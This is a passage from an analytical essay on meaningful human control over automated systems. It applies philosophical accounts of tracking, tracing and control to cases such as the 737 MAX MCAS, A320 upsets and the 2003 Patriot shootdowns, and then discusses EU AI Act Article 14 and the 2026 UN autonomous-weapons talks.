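In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being present, or "in the loop", is not enough for meaningful control. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but has no basis for deciding whether to press it. Even a person with a large effect on events may misunderstand the machine or be psychologically unable to respond appropriately.

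Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking requires the system to respond, in a way that others can verify, to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person responsible for those effects.

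Tracking is a test of what the system would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate it with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would therefore have called a husky in the snow a wolf. MCAS fails this test in the same way. It was meant to respond to a high angle of attack, but it responded to the position of a vane that only usually matched the true angle.

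The reasons a system tracks can belong to someone other than its operator. A self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its driver is in a hurry, so it may track lawmakers' reasons instead. The reasons can also be bad, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions. Responsibility may also trace back past the operator to other people. A pilot who neglected a check and was later trapped by the system may be to blame for the neglect. If the pilot checked properly and relied on engineers and inspectors who had not done their jobs, responsibility traces to them.

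The tracking condition is unclear about rare failures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need only be reliable enough for its purpose, but they don't say whether to judge reliability over all its flights or over the one on which a sensor fails. An aircraft design that responds correctly on 999,999 flights out of a million passes any sensible threshold for the fleet but fails completely on the remaining flight.

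### Four properties and nine principles

Engineers need something more specific to build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, a team that included van den Hoven, propose four properties:

1. People define explicitly the situations in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and it stays within them.
2. The people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in control.
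3. The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the machine does with the decisions of people who were aware of their moral responsibility when they made them.

They state the third property as an ordering:

*responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability*

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Ability depends on tools and time as well as skill. A car that alerts its driver at the last second reduces the driver's ability to respond, even if the driver may legally take over at any time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that operators should not serve as scapegoats.

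Of the four, this property is the most useful for judging failures, because ability can be measured. If crews in a realistic simulator recover from a fault half the time, a design that depends on them to recover every time gives them more responsibility than ability. The first property is harder to guarantee. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest envelope protection as one way to keep a system within its limits, but on Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829 envelope protection pushed the nose down in response to false data.

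Calvert compared research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare and derived nine principles of meaningful human control. Two are tracking and tracing. A third distinguishes proximal control, by people and machines close to the operation, from distal control, by designers, regulators and society. The other six are to treat the system as a whole, apply meaningful human control to both design and evaluation, update machines and people as experience grows, involve a broad range of stakeholders, make the division of work between person and machine clear, and ensure redundancy.

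Calvert says the theory of meaningful human control left out redundancy. Adding it improves the theory, but he counts the user as one possible form of redundancy and gives no way to work out how good a backup the user is. Boeing also treated pilots as a backup. A principle of redundancy needs a measured success rate for each backup, human or mechanical, and an estimate of how often one cause will disable several of them.

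### Control as reaching one's goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of what people want rather than in terms of the machine, as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must be plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise.

In their account, control has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to counteract disturbances. The goals of any subordinate people or systems must be sufficiently aligned with their own. The requirement for capacity comes from the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby, who called it "requisite variety". A heating system lacks requisite variety if it is too weak for a blizzard or measures the temperature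 only once a year.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do as configured. For example, the Dali's electrical system could have restored power quickly, but not with its breakers in manual mode.

Under this definition, control is also relative to a person or group and to the level of the goal. A delivery company can control whether its parcels arrive without controlling how each driver steers. Nobody has absolute control, because no control loop is perfect and no system can counteract every disturbance. This definition is the most favourable to automation, since an airline may be firmly in control of getting passengers to Delhi even while its pilots are unable to move the elevators for five seconds.

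### The argument from lost power

The case for saying that uncorrectable failures defeat human control has two premises:

1. A person has meaningful control over an outcome only if they have the power to change it.
2. Some failures leave operators without the power to change the outcome.
3. Operators therefore do not have meaningful control over the outcome of those failures.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrow. It doesn't imply that nobody controls the machine or that automation took the power away.

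The second premise is true, but the number of failures it covers depends on what counts as power. One simple measure is

*operator's power = chance of a safe outcome with the operator's best action − chance with no action*

This was close to zero on JetBlue 1230, because the autopilot was already correcting the drop, and zero on the Air India flight for as long as the control surfaces did not respond.

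The 737 MAX is harder to classify. A crew could have trimmed the nose back up with the electric switches and then used the cutout switches, so if "best action" means the best one that existed, all three crews had a great deal of power. If it means the best action that a trained crew would probably find with the stick shaker active and the instruments disagreeing, they had much less. The second reading is better, because someone locked in a room with a combination lock can physically open the door, but we would not say they were free to leave unless they had a reasonable chance of finding the combination. This reading also makes control a matter of degree, with most failures falling between full control and none.

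The first premise is more controversial, because Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory is behind tracking and tracing, reject it. They hold that responsibility depends on the process that actually produced the action, and that the person need not have been able to bring about anything else. In one of their examples, a learner steers a car to the right while an instructor with a second set of controls is ready to make it go right if the learner does not. The learner could not have made the car go anywhere else, but still guided it.

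This is a good reason to doubt the premise as a claim about responsibility in general, but it doesn't show that the operator has control in the cases at issue. The learner's steering moves the car, whereas by Airbus's account the Air India copilot's sidestick moved nothing, so the copilot was not guiding the aircraft either. The first premise can therefore be weakened to say that a person has control only if their decisions shape the outcome or could have changed it. The conclusion still holds for failures where neither is true.

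### Can designers and regulators hold the control instead?

The obvious objection is that people other than the crew can have control. Airbus and the regulators removed the suspected software weakness from almost the whole A320 fleet in a few days, which no crew could have done. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can be in control from a distance and well before the event. Roorda proposes that commanders can control a weapon with no operator present at the attack, provided they follow NATO's targeting procedures when they decide to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the principle but doubt that following a procedure ensures that a commander understands the weapon.

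Designers and regulators, however, have more control over kinds of failure than over individual failures. They can prevent a failure they foresee, but they can correct the design for an unforeseen one only after it happens. For the 737 MAX, that correction came after 346 deaths, so it could benefit only later passengers.

Control can also be lost when two groups each rely on the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take the important decisions, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. MCAS was a similar case. Boeing knew that MCAS could activate wrongly and relied on pilots to correct it. The Lion Air pilots were responsible for their aircraft, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

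The original MCAS probably failed the tracing condition on a strict reading. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just someone to blame. A defender could reply that somebody at Boeing was surely in a position to understand the danger, which is all that the condition literally demands. But nearly every design error would satisfy that literal reading in hindsight.

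The objection succeeds in some cases. A machine can be under human control even when its operator is powerless, provided its designers have identified the failure, tested the response and built a recovery that doesn't need the operator. One example is the F-16 that recovered itself while its pilot was unconscious. The objection fails when the design relies on the operator to correct the failure, because the designers' control then depends on the operator's.

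### Moral crumple zones

Moving control to designers is fair to operators only if responsibility moves too, and the anthropologist Madeleine Elish has argued that it often doesn't. Instead, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had only limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish calls this a **moral crumple zone**, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

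People often cite the Tempe crash as another example. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But unlike the Air India copilot, she had working controls and probably would have had enough time to use them if she had been watching the road. Both were responsible, the operator for looking away and Uber for depending on someone not to look away. The unfairness is that only she faced a criminal penalty.

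In 2026, a French appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus and held them solely responsible despite the pilots' inputs. That may have placed too little blame on the pilots. The ordering proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggests a fairer rule, which is to blame people for what they could reasonably have done with the information, time and controls they had. Under that rule, a pilot would bear little blame for a stall that began in confusion and none for a hydraulic failure.

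On Elish's argument, the lack of control matters even when nobody could have prevented the harm. If the law or the public assumes that whoever sits at the controls is in control, operators will be blamed for failures they could not have corrected. Operators don't necessarily need more power, because acknowledging how little they had would also solve the problem.

### Safer machines and hopeless failures

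Another objection is that people care about arriving safely, not about who moves the aircraft's elevators. If automation prevents more accidents than it causes, people get more of what they want and so gain control in the sense Chin and colleagues use. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argues that people can keep control over larger goals by giving up control over details. Pilots gave up making continuous small corrections long ago, and passengers now die far less often than they did in the 1970s.

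This is a strong reason to prefer the safer machine, but safety is a slightly different subject from control. A passenger who buys a ticket to Delhi and reliably gets there has set a goal and achieved it. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the passenger seems to be in control of getting to Delhi, yet nobody would hold the passenger responsible if the aircraft crashed. Meaningful human control was supposed to connect control with responsibility, which a record of good outcomes does not do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also distinguish control from good outcomes, since they regard meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

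When safety conflicts with the operator's power to intervene, safety should usually take priority if the failure lasts only a few seconds. The operator's power has little value in that time, and designers can take responsibility instead. For failures that last minutes or hours, designers can often avoid the conflict by including both automatic recovery and a usable manual backup.

Simple machines have also always had failures that nobody could correct. If the steering linkage of a 1950s car broke on a bend, the driver could do no more about it than the Air India copilot could about his failure. An uncorrectable failure is therefore not evidence against automation by itself. Critics of fly-by-wire have to compare it with aircraft whose cables could jam or snap, and nobody seems to have counted the uncorrectable failures in both kinds of aircraft.

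Still, a part that stops working, such as a broken steering rod, differs from a machine that keeps acting, as MCAS did when it moved the stabilizer again after the crew had corrected it. It also matters whether a better design was available. Separate switches for MCAS and the pilots' electric trim would have left the Ethiopian crew a usable control, so their loss of power resulted from a design choice that engineers could have made differently. For the Air India flight, nobody can say whether a reasonable alternative design existed until investigators find the cause.

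### Where the verdicts differ

| | 737 MAX | JetBlue 1230 | Air India 2379 | Qantas 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's information, time and power | Inadequate on both fatal flights | No time | No power for about five seconds | Adequate, after 50 minutes of diagnosis |
| Tracking | Failed while the sensor was wrong | Failed for seconds, then returned | Failed for seconds, then returned | Mostly held |
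| Tracing | Doubtful | Doubtful before the recall | Unknown until the cause is found | Held, through the crew |
| Responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability | Responsibility exceeded ability | Authority exceeded ability for seconds | Authority exceeded ability for seconds | Held |
| Redundancy | One sensor, with pilots as the backup | Second computer took over, but people were hurt | Three systems seemed to fail together | Enough survived |
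| Goals reliably achieved | No | Safe landing, but with injuries | Safe landing, but with injuries | Yes |

The accounts agree on two of the aircraft. The original 737 MAX did badly under every account. The crew of 28 October 2018 landed safely, but Chin and colleagues require goals to be achieved reliably, and one success in three flights does not meet that requirement.

Qantas Flight 32 met nearly all of these criteria. Its computer was not tracking the crew's reasons when it proposed moving fuel into a leaking tank, but the crew could decline. On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down without the pilots' approval. The quality of the automation's judgement therefore matters less for control when a person has time to refuse its advice than when the automation acts on its own.

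Whether the two A320s were under meaningful human control during their upsets is disputed. Neither was for several seconds if control depends on the operator's power. But if it depends on whether people reliably achieve their goals, the airlines remained largely in control, because both aircraft landed and such upsets are extremely rare. Tracking gives a different answer for those seconds than for the flight as a whole.

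The ordering of responsibility, authority and ability gives an odd result when a failure cannot be corrected. A captain keeps legal authority over an aircraft whose controls have stopped responding, so authority exceeds ability. Taking that authority away for five seconds would achieve nothing, but it matters that nobody holds the captain responsible for those seconds. With that correction, the ordering sensibly assigns responsibility for the upsets on all four aircraft to whoever designed, maintained and approved the parts that failed, if investigators can find them.

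### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The operators in the A320 upsets had no power, but two shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq show that operators can have the power to prevent a disaster and still have very poor control. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

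The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew queried the aircraft's identification system and received no response, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognizing generic threats rather than the ones Iraq had or the signs of a false alarm. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, which limited what the crew could learn from other units. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

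In the F/A-18 case, the supposed target was a ballistic missile. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, reports that the launchers were in automatic mode. When an officer ordered them to readiness, the system fired, although nobody had intended to order it to fire.

A US Defense Science Board task force concluded that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks. If the computer had classified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights correctly (a hypothetical rate) and mistaken the rest for missiles, it would have reported about four false missiles for every nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile identifications would have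 been wrong. A crew that did not know how many identifications were likely to be false could not judge how far to trust the display.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn of the same danger in nuclear early warning, where people might surrender their judgement to an automated system in a crisis. They also think well-designed automation could give decision-makers more time, which the Tornado's crew needed the battery to take.

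A missile launch cannot be reversed, whereas a pilot can try to recover from most aircraft failures until the aircraft hits something. The Patriot crew's chance to correct the error effectively ended when the missile left. Waiting was not clearly safe either, because an operator who thinks a missile is coming has to weigh a mistaken launch against the death of their own crew. Campaigners for human control over each attack usually leave out this risk and treat doing nothing as the harmless choice.

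These crews could have saved the aircraft by holding fire, so they satisfied the first premise of the argument from lost power. But the veto alone did not make their control meaningful, because they also needed better information and more time. Both the operator-centred accounts and the ordering of responsibility and ability explain why. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. The changes to displays and training matter most, because an operator who has learned to trust the computer will usually approve what it proposes.

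### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the best-known attempt to turn human oversight into law. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
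- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This account focuses on the operator and gives designers a duty to make the operator's role possible. It covers information and power in some detail but sets no minimum for time. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because training and instructions did not prevent the bias in the experiments.

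The stop button would help least in the failures where people need it most. An aircraft, for example, cannot safely stop in flight. The Boeing 737 MAX's cutout switches acted as a stop button for the automatic trim, and they worked, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew then could not turn the manual trim wheel. A better rule would also cover which controls remain after the operator presses the button and whether people can use them in the time left.

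These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. An EU amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. The Act leaves civil aircraft, motor vehicles and marine equipment to their own safety laws. New EU rules on AI under those laws must take the Act's requirements into account, so Article 14 may apply indirectly to airliners through rules that EASA has not yet finished. The Act directly covers AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, but not a car's own driving software. It also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably does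 not cover MCAS or the A320's flight-control laws. It exempts military systems altogether.

### The weapons talks after November 2026

Rules for military systems depend on other negotiations, chiefly those under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN's Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

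According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several formal meetings were cancelled earlier in the week because Russia objected to the procedure.

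Reactions differed mainly over whether a mandate without a promised treaty counts as progress. The UN's disarmament chief called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The Committee wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. An agreement to draft something is a real change after more than a decade of talks, but the states most likely to build these weapons have not agreed to be bound by the result.

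News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that before the conference the experts had reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, but had not settled its legal status. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants the instrument to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. If it defined that control only as a person's ability to approve or stop an attack, the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would comply. To exclude such a case, the definition would have to specify what the person must know about the target and the system's error rate, and how much time they must have to decide.
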